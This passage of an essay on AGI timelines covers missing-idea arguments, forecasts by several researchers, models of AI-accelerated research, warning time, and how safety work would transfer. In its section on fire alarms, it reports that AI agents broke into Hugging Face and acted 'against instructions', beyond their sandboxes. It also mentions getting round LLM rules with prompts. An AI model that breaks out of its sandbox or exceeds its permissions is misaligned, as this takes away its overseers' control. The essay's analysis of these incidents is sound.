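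Many people expected a smaller speedup. Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI makes better AI). METR also saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, which counts somewhat against the worry about experiments. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

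If breakthroughs also came twice as fast as the rate since 2010 of one every four years, the chance of one within five years would rise from 71% to 92%. But METR measured progress on tasks with clear answers, and much of that progress can come from running more experiments and fixing bugs faster. The best direct evidence about ideas comes from OpenAI's interviews. Researchers credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said Codex, the company's coding agent, helped generate key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. One researcher had "no confidence" that their own advantage in ideas would last. OpenAI hasn't said what the insights were, and they could be closer in importance to RMSNorm than to the transformer.

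### Solving a problem and inventing a concept

The proofs of 2026 are public, so they are easier to judge. In November, Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which implies that, for most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof shows that the equations for a moving fluid can break down in a finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) counts 722 manuscripts in OpenAI's October release, in 372 families of related results. OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error.

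In the famous cases, people had already stated exactly what needed proving. A system can be superb at answering such questions and still be poor at coming up with a new concept. The philosopher Toby Ord describes the difference by adding a third term, *hyperpolation*, to interpolation and extrapolation. Interpolation estimates values between known data points, extrapolation continues past the end of them, and hyperpolation generalises into a dimension the data don't cover.

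For example, suppose all your measurements lie on the line y = 0 and follow the rule f = x². Predicting f at x = 10 when your data stop at x = 5 is extrapolation, while predicting it at a point off the line is hyperpolation. The rules x² + y² and x² − y² both fit the data perfectly, and you can't find out which is right by taking more measurements on the line. You need some other reason to choose, such as a belief that f should look the same in every direction.

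Ord thinks this kind of generalisation is linked to creativity and that AI is weak at it. The distinction is clear for points on a graph but hard to apply to an LLM, because nobody can list the dimensions of everything people have written. A new concept in mathematics might lie outside all those dimensions or combine old concepts in an unusual way. The 2026 proofs may well contain new concepts, but these would be hard to spot in a proof as long as the one for the Riemann hypothesis.

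Hassabis has suggested the more concrete test of training an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. A pass would be very impressive if no later text had got into the training data. A failure would be harder to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1911 than developers use to train a modern LLM, so the system might simply be too weak.

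The test may also require more than AI research does. None of Barnett's 36 innovations looks much like relativity, and researchers built the transformer around a known attention mechanism. Some of the supposed gaps are also fairly well-posed problems. For example, a researcher can state what continual learning should achieve, try a method and measure whether it works. The proofs are therefore better evidence about AI research than they would be if the missing idea were a new question. The main difference between proving theorems and AI research is the feedback, since Lean checks a step cheaply and with certainty, while a training experiment can be slow, expensive and ambiguous.

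Kokotajlo expects paradigm shifts to follow soon after AI automates research. His group models coding separately from "research taste", the ability to choose directions and experiments and to learn from the results. OpenAI's researchers find this ability lacking. With the median settings, improvements in taste alone would not produce runaway progress, because each doubling of the speedup would take 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of the simulations, though, the doublings get shorter.

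### When each idea speeds up the next

Models with a constant rate of breakthroughs can't represent this feedback. Li and colleagues study a model that can. A measures the capability of AI software, and AI does all the research, so a higher A also means more research effort. Ideas arrive at random, and each one multiplies A by the same factor:

Rate of new ideas = κ × A^ε, where ε = λ − β

Here κ is a constant, and λ and β have the same meaning as before. If ε is positive, the extra research effort outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and each idea brings the next one sooner. With the estimates above, ε is 0.39.

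Without randomness, the calculation is short. Capability starts out growing at a rate that would double it in 4.5 months. Because growth keeps speeding up, the first doubling takes only 3.9 months, and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before. The times add up to

3.94 + 3.01 + 2.29 + … = 16.65 months

At that point the equation gives infinite capability. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the date marks where the model stops making sense.

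With randomness, the date depends on the size of the ideas:

| Each idea multiplies capability by | Average time, in months | 5–95% range, in months | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 16.7 | 15.5–17.9 | almost 0 |
| 1.1 | 17.0 | 13.4–21.0 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 19.0 | 9.7–31.9 | 14% |
| 10 | 25.2 | 6.9–57.0 | 20% |

When each idea raises capability by 1%, about 15 arrive in the first month and luck averages out. The first idea takes 15 months on average if each one multiplies capability by ten. That is more than half of the whole wait, and the feedback can't help until that idea arrives. For a given average wait, a mixture of large and small ideas would make the date less predictable than ideas of equal size.

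Li and colleagues stress that these numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. The numbers don't account for compute or data, and nobody has measured how large a typical idea is. The result also depends heavily on ε. If β were higher than λ, capability would keep growing but never run away. Even with a positive ε, a fixed delay between having an idea and building it into the AI researchers keeps capability finite at every date. Growth would still be extremely fast. With a three-month delay, the logarithm of capability would eventually double about every six months.

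The model also treats all ideas as interchangeable, so any idea speeds up the search for the next. Someone who thinks AGI needs one particular concept could accept the calculation and still doubt that a thousand improvements to LLMs would lead to that concept. That person would mainly want to know whether AI's research taste improves along with its ability to write code and run experiments.

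## What claims about missing ideas imply for dates

Most of the best-known people who say AI lacks a basic idea still think AGI could arrive within about ten years. The table gives each person's most recent dated forecast. The years in brackets count from when the person spoke.

| Person | When | Event | Forecast | Earlier statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | October 2024 | Human-level AI | Several years, perhaps a decade (by about 2034) | March 2024: not soon |
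| Marcus | December 2025 | AGI | Not in 2026 or 2027 | June 2022: not by 2029 |
| Chollet | August 2025 | AGI | About 5 years (2030) | Previously about 10 years |
| Sutskever | November 2025 | AI that learns as well as a person | 5 to 20 years (2030–2045) | July 2023: superintelligence could arrive this decade |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | AI with all human cognitive abilities | 2 to 3 years (2028–2029) | January 2026: 5 to 10 years |
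| Byrnes | 2025 | The next paradigm | "Probably 5 to 25 years" (2030–2050) | – |

*2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor's yearly collection, lists the forecasts by Sutskever and Byrnes. The forecasts concern different events, so their ranges aren't directly comparable. Byrnes gives a date for a new paradigm, not for AGI, and adds that nobody really knows. Marcus has only said when AGI won't arrive.

LeCun predicted in January 2025 that a new paradigm would replace LLMs within three to five years, but his recent statements don't include dates. In November 2026 he said that training on text alone can never produce human-level intelligence (reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能*, 2026). Even if that is true, it may tell us little about today's leading models, which also learn from images and from trial and error. In October he told a meeting in Seoul that AI advances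 gradually in many fields, so a superhuman AI can't appear suddenly (reported by the South Korean outlet iNews24 in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*, 2026). That doesn't imply a date, because gradual progress could reach human level in five years or in fifty.

Hassabis has changed his forecast most often. In May 2023 he said human-level AI could be just a few years away (Bove, 2023, *CEO of Google’s DeepMind says we could be ‘just a few years’*). In January 2025 he said three to five years, and a year later he told Kantrowitz five to ten. The Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (2026) reports, in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”*, that in April 2026 he said AGI was very likely within five years, in June he said three to five years, and in October two to three. In calendar years, his forecast moved from 2028–2030 to 2031–2036 and then back to 2028–2029. Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI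 Within Three Years*, notes that news outlets disagree about some of the earlier figures. Hassabis has also more cautiously put the chance of AGI by 2030 at about 50%, according to the newsletter The AI Corner.

### Marcus's bets

Marcus has done more than most critics to make his predictions testable. In 2022 Elon Musk said he would be surprised if AGI hadn't arrived by 2029. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) challenged him to bet on it in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, but Musk never accepted. He would have won if AI could do at least three of five tasks Marcus had proposed: follow a film, understand a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and turn mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check.

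Musk might have won, since forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 96% chance that AI would manage more than two of Marcus's tasks before 2030. For individual tasks, they gave 99% for the novel and 90% for the proofs.

The bet that Marcus did make is harder for AI to win. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, set out the terms in December 2024. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, wins if AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027:

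- **Things ordinary adults can do:** follow a new film, understand a new novel, write short biographies without making anything up, and learn almost any new video game within hours.
- **Expert work:** write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases, and reliably produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert.
- **Work at the limit of human ability:** write Pulitzer-quality books, write Oscar-quality screenplays, make Nobel-quality discoveries, and turn proofs into checkable form.

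A panel of judges will decide whether each task was feasible at modest cost, for which the bet suggests a million dollars of compute and ten person-weeks of work. For the proofs, AI has to convert 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. Brundage has promised to donate $20,000 and Marcus $2,000 whatever happens, and the winner chooses the charity that receives the loser's donation. The stakes therefore don't imply that Brundage is at least 91% confident, as they would if only the loser had to donate.

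The bet is still open, and AI has come much closer on several tasks. Claude helped produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, which suggests that converting ordinary proofs into formal ones is within reach. GPT-6 Astra can learn the games in ARC-AGI-3, though these are much simpler than most commercial games. Agents write very large programs, but the bet's conditions of "reliably" and "bug-free" are demanding.

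Brundage loses if AI fails more than two tasks, so it must complete at least one of the book, the screenplay and the discovery, with little or no human involvement. The Riemann proof probably wouldn't count, because of Alpöge's guidance. Marcus therefore still looks more likely to win. Soon after the bet was made, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him an 83% chance. But his win wouldn't show that AGI was still missing. As a commenter on the bet pointed out, few people can write a Pulitzer-quality book, so an AI that could do nearly all human cognitive work might fail all three of those tasks.

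### How earlier predictions turned out

Marcus also predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025, which Taylor marks as correct. Most of the predictions about 2025 that Taylor scored overestimated AI, partly because people who expect dramatic progress are more likely to make notable predictions about the next year. Some of these predictions were only slightly wrong. One forecaster gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous math problems, in 2025. OpenAI released its Navier-Stokes proof about nine months after that deadline.

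LeCun and Chollet have made fewer testable predictions. LeCun's 2022 prediction about a "GPT-5000" failed within a year. Chollet was right that o3 would do badly on ARC-AGI-2, but he had been wrong to think that models like o1 couldn't beat the first ARC test. All three critics have been better at identifying weaknesses than at predicting how long they would last.

According to 80,000 Hours, forecasters became more pessimistic during 2025, partly because of interviews in which researchers said AI needed continual learning or some other major change. Then, at the end of the year, coding agents improved enormously within about two months. Rob Wiblin, who presents the programme, could find no progress on continual learning or world models to explain this. More scaling and reinforcement learning seemed to have been enough. AI's weaknesses were real, but it could do much more despite them than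 many people had assumed.

### Turning a missing idea into a forecast

Let q be the probability that AGI needs a new idea. If it doesn't, AGI arrives when developers have scaled up existing methods far enough. If it does, two things have to happen: developers need enough compute for the new method, and someone has to find the idea and then develop it. AGI arrives at the later of those two dates. So the chance of AGI by year t is

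P(t) = (1 − q) × S(t) + q × N(t)

S(t) is the chance that scaling produces AGI by year t if no new idea is needed. N(t) is the chance that developers have both enough compute and a fully developed version of the new idea by year t.

Suppose S is 60% for the next five years and q is 0.7. Suppose also that today's compute is already enough for the new method, and that developing the idea takes two years. Someone then has to find it within three years. If it is about as big as the transformer, which is nine years old, Lindy's law gives a 25% chance of that (3/12). The chance of AGI within five years is

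0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 25% = 18% + 17.5%, or about 36%

Now suppose AGI needs five ideas, found one after another at a rate of 0.25 a year. The chance of finding all five within three years is about 0.1%. The total falls to about 18%, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that no idea is missing.

The next table varies the assumptions. Except in the first row, q is 0.7.

| What AGI needs | Development lag | AGI within 5 years |
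|---|---|---|
| No new idea | – | 60% |
| One idea, at 0.25 a year | 2 years | 55% |
| One idea, under Lindy's law | 2 years | 36% |
| Two ideas in sequence, at 0.25 a year | 2 years | 30% |
| One idea, under Lindy's law | 4 years | 25% |
| Five ideas in sequence, at 0.25 a year | 2 years | 18% |

Being 70% sure that an idea is missing hardly changes the forecast if such ideas turn up every four years, but it cuts the forecast by more than two-thirds if five of them have to come in sequence. Even then, the chance of AGI is nearly one in five (last row). To forecast a 1% chance, someone would have to be about 98% sure that AGI needs those five ideas.

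Even if an idea is certainly missing (q = 1), AGI within ten years isn't necessarily unlikely. Under Lindy's law and with a two-year lag, the chance is 47% if one transformer-sized idea is missing and 5% if five must be found in sequence.

A critic who wants to make a claim about dates therefore has to give five things:

- **The milestone.** AI that can do most office work might need fewer new ideas than AI that could discover relativity.
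- **The probability that a new idea is necessary.** "LLMs aren't enough" sounds like certainty, but few people would bet on it at 100 to 1.
- **The number of ideas,** and whether researchers can look for them at the same time.
- **The rate at which such ideas arrive,** which depends on how big they are.
- **The development lag,** including any wait for compute.

Hassabis comes closest among the people in the first table, since he has said how likely it is that ideas are missing and how many there could be. LeCun has described in great detail what is missing, but that covers only part of the list.

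### Whether Hassabis contradicts himself

Critics have accused Hassabis of inconsistency. In his January 2025 interview he said AI still lacked reasoning, planning, long-term memory and the ability to invent new theories, then almost immediately said AGI was probably three to five years away. One critic couldn't see what justified this confidence, since these research problems are old and Hassabis didn't seem sure his list was complete.

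The two statements are compatible. In April 2026 Hassabis gave even odds that a big idea was missing and thought there would be two at most. If he is right, AGI could arrive soon even if nobody finds a new idea for years.

His latest forecast is harder to justify. Suppose one and two missing ideas are equally likely, big ideas arrive once every four years, and development takes one year. New ideas then add only about 12 percentage points to the chance of AGI within three years. To think AGI is more likely than not in that time, Hassabis would have to be at least 76% sure that existing techniques will produce it within three years if nothing is missing. If big ideas arrive once every eight years, he would have to be 88% sure.

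That is a lot of confidence in techniques he said in January were nowhere near his standard of Einstein-level creativity. According to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he said in May that he was increasingly confident the industry had found the right technical path, and he pointed to the progress of agents. 澎湃新闻 adds that his October forecast drew partly on work at Isomorphic Labs, his drug discovery company. The progress of agents is good evidence that AI will soon do much more ordinary work. Better drug design is weaker evidence about whether a general system could come up with a new theory of physics.

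Hassabis might also have changed his mind since April about whether anything is missing. If q is 0.2 instead of 0.5 and the other assumptions stay the same, he would need to be only about 56% sure that existing techniques will be enough in time. An updated probability from him, along with his updated dates, would help.

### From "not LLMs" to "not soon"

Sceptics face the opposite charge, that they treat an argument against LLMs as an argument against AGI arriving soon. The charge doesn't fit most of the people in the first table. LeCun, Chollet and Sutskever have all said that present methods aren't enough, but have given date ranges that include the early 2030s.

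In October 2025 Bouchard argued that LLMs won't scale to AGI, that nobody can tell how long the next paradigm will take, and that the chance of AGI within seven years is below 0.1%. An estimate that low requires near certainty that a new idea is needed. If scaling would have a 60% chance of producing AGI in that time without a new idea being needed, Bouchard would have to be more than 99.8% sure that one is needed. Bouchard defines AGI strictly, as AI that learns from as few examples as a person and is at least as reliable, so 60% may be too high. Even at 10%, Bouchard would have to be more than 99% sure.

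Bouchard does give a reason to expect a long wait even if someone finds the idea tomorrow, which is that a new idea takes years to develop. Seven years after the first GPT model, LLMs still weren't AGI. People who expect AGI from LLMs mostly thought it would take another two to seven years, so by their estimate, going from the first GPT model to AGI would take 9 to 14 years. A new paradigm that takes as long couldn't produce AGI by 2032 unless someone has already started on it.

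Byrnes replied that researchers now have much more compute and better software than in 2018, so a new paradigm could develop faster. Another commenter objected that companies have built much of this for LLMs, and that a different approach would meet its own bottlenecks. Both points seem right. Researchers spent part of the time since 2018 waiting for bigger data centres, which a new method could use from the start, but nobody knows how much of the rest it could skip. Under Lindy's law, even a six-year lag leaves about a 10% chance that a transformer-sized idea will arrive and lead to AGI within seven years. To get below 0.1%, Bouchard has to be almost certain that the lag is longer than six years.

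Some of Bouchard's evidence also no longer holds. Bouchard said an LLM would fail if asked to play a video game it had never seen or to come up with a new scientific insight. Within about a year, Astra was finishing unfamiliar games and AI had proved several famous conjectures. Bouchard also doubted that agents would improve rapidly, but they did so about two months later.

### What forecasters expect

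The worked example puts AGI later than the main forecasting sites do. In December 2025, AI Futures Project cited a combination of questions on Metaculus and Manifold, a prediction market, that gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030, while the example gives 36% by the end of 2031. For the example to give 50% with the other assumptions unchanged, q would have to be about 0.3, so these forecasters may think it fairly unlikely that AGI needs a transformer-sized idea. They may also expect such ideas to arrive faster.

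| Forecast | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus and Manifold, combined (2025) | AGI | 2030 |
| GATE, Epoch AI's economic model | AGI | 2034 |
| Survey of AI researchers (2023) | AI does every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| The same survey | Machines could do every job better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |

Asking about whole occupations instead of tasks changed the survey answer by 69 years, although the two questions are nearly the same. That makes the survey poor evidence for any particular date. AI Futures Project also thinks most of these experts haven't considered the question very carefully.

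All of these forecasts predate the advances of 2026, so new ones would probably give earlier dates. They also give only a median, which can hide a lot of uncertainty. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, put his median for the full automation of coding in mid-2032, with a 10% chance of it happening by mid-2027 and a 10% chance of it taking until after 2085. The long upper tail leaves room for something important to be missing, even though the median is only a few years away.

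There is also a bet on transformative AI, *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), agreed in August. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that American real GDP per person will grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and one other person staked $240,000 that it won't. Growth is measured from the previous peak, so recovering from a crash doesn't count. At these stakes, MacAskill's side should expect to make money only if the chance of such growth is above 20%. Cotra's definition of transformative AI would require growth of about 32% a year, so MacAskill could win before AI is transformative in her sense. He could also lose after AGI has arrived, if companies take several years to put it to work.

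## How much warning there would be, and what can be prepared

Someone who expects AGI in 2045 could reasonably expect plenty of warning if compute were the obstacle. Suppose AGI needed 1,000 times as much compute as the largest training run so far, and the compute used in the largest runs grew fourfold a year. The gap would take about five years to close, and anyone who followed data centre construction could watch it shrink.

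The time spent waiting for a missing idea doesn't show how soon it will arrive. A commenter on *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) compares the wait to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. Before every roll, including the last, the player should expect to need 20 more on average.

Warning time is the time between a recognisable sign that AGI is near and its arrival. If one idea is missing, then roughly

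Warning time = development lag − time people take to recognise the idea

The amount of warning doesn't depend on how long the missing idea takes to arrive. If such ideas come every four years on average and take two years to develop, AGI is six years away on average. If they come every 20 years, it is 22 years away. Either way, the idea itself gives at most two years' warning.

If AGI requires several missing ideas rather than one, people could get more warning, because each discovery would bring AGI closer. But they would have to know how many ideas were left, and Yudkowsky expects that they still won't know after the next breakthrough.

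### Rutherford and Szilard

On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, a leading expert on radioactivity, dismissed hopes of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which a neutron hitting a nucleus releases more neutrons, which hit further nuclei. Stuart Russell uses the story to argue that sudden breakthroughs are unpredictable. "Betting against human ingenuity is foolhardy," he writes, in a passage quoted on Human Journey's page about his book *Human Compatible*.

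The story is a good argument against confident dismissals. It is less good as an example of a sudden change in what people could build:

| Date | Event | Time since Szilard's idea |
|---|---|---|
| September 1933 | Szilard thinks of the chain reaction | – |
| December 1938 | Chemists in Berlin split uranium | 5 years |
| March 1939 | Szilard detects the extra neutrons | 5½ years |
| December 1942 | The first reactor runs in Chicago | 9 years |
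| July 1945 | The first atomic bomb test | nearly 12 years |

For the first five years, Szilard had an idea but no element that would make it work. The later years went mostly into engineering. Ord (2022) lists a major political commitment, a supply of uranium and isotope separation among the bomb's requirements.

How much warning people had of the atomic bomb depended on who they were. Szilard had little doubt after his 1939 experiment, more than six years before the bomb, that the world was in for trouble. Enrico Fermi, who later built the Chicago reactor, was much less worried that year. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* (If Anyone Builds It) reports that when the physicist Isidor Rabi asked him about chain reactions, Fermi replied "Nuts!" and explained that he meant they were a remote possibility, about 10%. Most of the public learned about atomic weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima.

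### Whether anything could serve as a fire alarm

Yudkowsky's essay starts with a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but students with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks the students were afraid of looking foolish. He argues that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but when it rings, everyone knows that it is acceptable to leave.

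In "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that no event will make people agree AGI is close, because they can always dispute what a new result means. After Deep Blue beat Kasparov, for example, people could reasonably conclude that chess was easier than they had thought. Researchers can't rely on their own sense of difficulty either. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew.

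Such examples are easy to select in hindsight. Fermi's 10% may have been a reasonable forecast, since things with a 10% chance do happen. Yudkowsky accepts that people also said "fifty years" when the technology was fifty years away. He argues that not knowing how to build something feels much the same whether it is close or decades away, so the feeling is weak evidence about the date.

Grace (2021) doubts that fire alarms work as Yudkowsky describes. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a fire alarm also rang, and the group still stayed in the room. She thinks people usually respond to a danger as evidence accumulates, discussion grows and a few individuals risk embarrassment by speaking early. People responded to climate change without waiting for a single event that settled the matter. A commenter on *Beyond fire alarms*, a copy of her essay, replies that alarms may well be rare,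 but that this is the problem, because somebody has to invest in creating one.

The events of 2026 support parts of both arguments. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, Bengio told the UN Security Council that companies' agents had acted dangerously and "against instructions" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). LeCun said the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

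Experts did dispute the evidence, as Yudkowsky expected, but the issue reached the Security Council anyway, which fits Grace's account better. Yudkowsky also imagined that after a flood of striking results, sober sceptics would say only that AGI might be 15 years away. Hassabis, who is hardly a sceptic but does think ideas may be missing, now puts it two or three years away.

These warnings are about LLM agents, though. They might make governments more ready to act on any kind of AI, or lead them to watch only the companies that build LLMs.

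### Development lag and unused compute

ChatGPT came five years after the transformer. Scott Alexander argues on Astral Codex Ten that most of those years went into scaling up, which companies have now done. If someone finds a new paradigm in 2030, any leading company willing to bet on it could quickly supply enough compute to train models the size of a human brain.

The amount of warning depends on how much computation the new method needs. In 2025 a commenter on Byrnes's work estimated that 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a rough figure for the computation in a human lifetime, cost about $200,000. Cotra's lifetime anchor is about 30,000 times higher and would cost about $7 billion at the same price per FLOP, which the largest companies could afford. Developers of a method that learned as efficiently as a brain probably wouldn't have to wait for more chips.

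People also need time to see what an idea can do. Many language researchers understood the transformer's potential only when GPT-3 appeared in 2020. That gave them about two years' warning of ChatGPT rather than five, while much of the public had none.

Byrnes expects far less warning from the next paradigm. He thinks it will resemble the learning algorithm of the human cortex, and that one gaming graphics card might be enough to train a human-level system. Once the method does anything clearly impressive, he expects it to need at most about 30 person-years of research to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. That research would take between zero and two years. *AI 2027* forecast that the same stretch would take millions of person-years.

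LLMs become useful early because they imitate human writing, but he thinks imitation makes it hard to go far beyond what people know. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned chess by playing against itself. He expects most of the difficulty to come before such a system could do useful intellectual work, and the ability that got it to human level would soon take it further. Meanwhile it would look unimpressive next to LLMs, since few people would pay for a new method until it did something LLMs couldn't.

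Kokotajlo also suspects that longer timelines mean a faster takeoff, the change from roughly human-level AI to something far more capable. One reason to think so is that chips keep improving during the wait. If the price of compute halves every two and a half years, as Cotra assumed, an idea that arrives ten years later can use 16 times as much compute for the same money.

One argument for gradual change is that prototypes preceded some earlier advances. GPT-3 had two weaker predecessors, and STaR came two years before OpenAI's first reasoning model. A half-working brain-like system might also be useful well before it reached human level, because developers could make up for its weaknesses by running it faster or making many copies. Several competitors would probably build such systems, and some would publish their methods.

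Byrnes replies that gradual progress needs a bottleneck that researchers can remove only slowly, and he can't think of one. Ordinary engineering seems a plausible bottleneck, since only part of the work on LLMs would carry over.

Byrnes's hardware estimate is also doubtful. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, which at one byte each would take up thousands of times more memory than a gaming card has. He can answer that a computer needn't store every connection separately, but nobody has built a system that shows this.

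A jump as abrupt as the one he describes could happen only if the new method needed little compute and little engineering, and stayed obscure until it was nearly finished. This is possible, but each condition makes it less likely. A planner could reasonably assume a year or two of useful warning, and also prepare for almost none.

### How soon anyone could detect an acceleration

If progress came from many small ideas, an observer might notice that they were arriving faster and faster. Li and colleagues calculated how long this would take in their model of AI that does its own research. They imagine an ideal observer who sees every idea as it arrives and must decide between two explanations:

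- Ideas arrive at a constant average rate.
- Each idea multiplies the rate by e^ℓ, so the next one tends to arrive sooner.

The observer knows the starting rate and ℓ, decides only once, and accepts at most a 5% chance of error either way. When ℓ is small, the number of ideas the observer has to see is about

n = 3.19 × ℓ^(−2/3)

The power of −2/3 comes from how the evidence accumulates. After k ideas, the two explanations differ by kℓ in the logarithm of the rate they predict, and the next wait provides evidence proportional to (kℓ)². Over n ideas, the total is proportional to ℓ²n³. The observer can be confident once this total reaches a fixed level, so the number of ideas needed is proportional to ℓ^(−2/3).

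In their example, ℓ is 0.39 times the natural logarithm of the factor by which each idea multiplies capability. If each idea improves capability by 1%, ℓ is about 0.0039 and the formula gives roughly 130 ideas. The table shows the exact thresholds. "Time left" is the time until capability becomes infinite in the model.

| Each idea multiplies capability by | Ideas needed | Average time to see them | Average time left | 5–95% range of time left |
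|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months | 9.4–10.8 months |
| 1.1 | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months | 4.4–6.9 months |
| 2 | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months | 0.9–2.8 months |
| 10 | 5 | 24.9 months | about 8 days | 2–19 days |

An observer has much more time if each idea adds only a little to capability, because they see many ideas before the acceleration has gone far. If each idea doubles capability, the observer can tell what is happening only when most of the time has gone.

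Suppose a government needs twelve months to prepare and wants a 95% chance of finishing in time. With doubling-sized ideas, it has to start while the average wait for the next idea is at least 5.6 months. The example begins with an average wait of 4.5 months, so even if the government started immediately, its chance of finishing in time would be below 95%.

These are illustrations rather than forecasts, and real observers have a harder job in most respects. If they don't know the starting rate, they might need about 1.6 times as many ideas, though Li and colleagues haven't proved this. If they also don't know how strong the acceleration might be, no fixed number of ideas is always enough. They also see only papers and products rather than a complete list of ideas. But an evaluator inside a company, as METR was at Anthropic, can use evidence that the model leaves out, such as interviews with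 staff.

The test can't detect a single decisive idea from a small laboratory, because an observer needs several ideas to see a trend. By then, the decisive one may already have been discovered.

### LeCun's case for engineering

LeCun thinks engineers can control the risks, but his view doesn't depend on today's LLMs being easy to control. 金融界 reports that he told the Seoul meeting in October that people can get around an LLM's rules with the right prompts, and that it is hard to constrain its behaviour completely with fine-tuning alone. He wants systems driven by explicit objectives, which would check safety constraints before they act. *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026) quotes him as saying that this requires a system that can predict the consequences of its own actions.

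His planner from 2022, which looks for the actions with the lowest total cost over the predicted states s₁ to s_T, suggests how this could work. A safety constraint G adds a condition:

Minimise C(s₁) + … + C(s_T), with G(s_t) ≤ 0 at every step t

For a robot, G could be the force its arm would exert on a person minus a safe maximum. The planner would reject any plan predicted to exceed that maximum, however well the plan did the job. If engineers kept G outside the user's control, a clever prompt could not change the maximum, though it could still change the robot's goal.

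This is more direct than training a model to refuse, which may not always work. But the check applies to predicted states, so a wrong prediction can let a dangerous action through, and V-JEPA 2's prediction errors built up over longer plans. A JEPA also discards details that are hard to predict, and G can't protect anything the representation leaves out. A rule like "don't harm this company's customers" is also much harder to express in numbers than a limit on a robot arm's force. A capable planner would search every plan that G permits, including harmful ones G's designers hadn't thought of.

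LeCun admits that building such systems isn't simple. According to iNews24, he also said that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. Aircraft became safe over decades as engineers tested designs and investigated crashes. AI developers could learn the same way if progress is as gradual as LeCun expects, but they would have very little time to learn from accidents if Byrnes is right about a sudden jump.

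LeCun told Forlini that the recent incidents were "totally preventable". That may be true, but one of the leading companies didn't prevent them. Bengio told the Security Council that the companies offer "no convincing technical solutions". LeCun's constraints might eventually become such a solution, but nobody has yet shown that they work in a system as capable as today's agents.

### What safety research would carry over

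Much current safety research concerns LLMs, and its value under another paradigm depends on which features of LLMs it relies on.

| Safety work | What it relies on | Under a different paradigm |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a model's written reasoning | The system reasons in words | Of little use for a planner that works with lists of numbers |
| Training on human ratings or written principles | The system already understands language | Useful once the system has learned language |
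| Interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings | Researchers can inspect the network | Methods may carry over, but most specific findings won't |
| Testing before release | The system stays much the same afterwards | Less reliable if the system keeps learning |
| Sandboxes, access limits and computer security | The system runs on computers that people control | Mostly carries over |
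| Monitoring large training runs | Dangerous systems need a lot of compute | Would fail if a gaming card were enough |

Work on LLMs is still worthwhile for people who think an idea is missing. They could be wrong, in which case existing methods could produce AGI soon. The next paradigm might also use an LLM as a component, and LLMs may help with safety research before the new systems exist. Byrnes expects that help to be modest, but he is even less hopeful about help from the new systems, because any system that could do useful safety research could also easily invent superintelligence.

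He therefore thinks researchers should work out how to control brain-like AI while it still looks irrelevant, and he studies the brain for that purpose. This is a reasonable approach for some researchers, but it is too specific to be the whole plan, because LeCun's planner and Chollet's program search would raise different problems.

Some preparations are useful whatever the missing idea is. Companies can build better sandboxes, protect their research from theft and practise shutting systems down. Governments can give independent evaluators access to companies and decide in advance who would act on a warning. Any preparation that takes longer than the warning time has to begin before the warning. If an agreement takes five years to negotiate and the warning comes two years before AGI, negotiations have to begin at least three years before the warning to finish in time, even if the median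 forecast still puts AGI decades away.

### Signs to watch

A high score on another benchmark would be weak evidence of a new paradigm, as the history of ARC suggests. Better signs would concern how a method learns and who is working on it:

- **Error falls faster with compute.** Researchers can train a new design at several sizes and compare it with a transformer. If its advantage grows with scale, as the transformer's did over the LSTM, the idea could matter even while the models are small.
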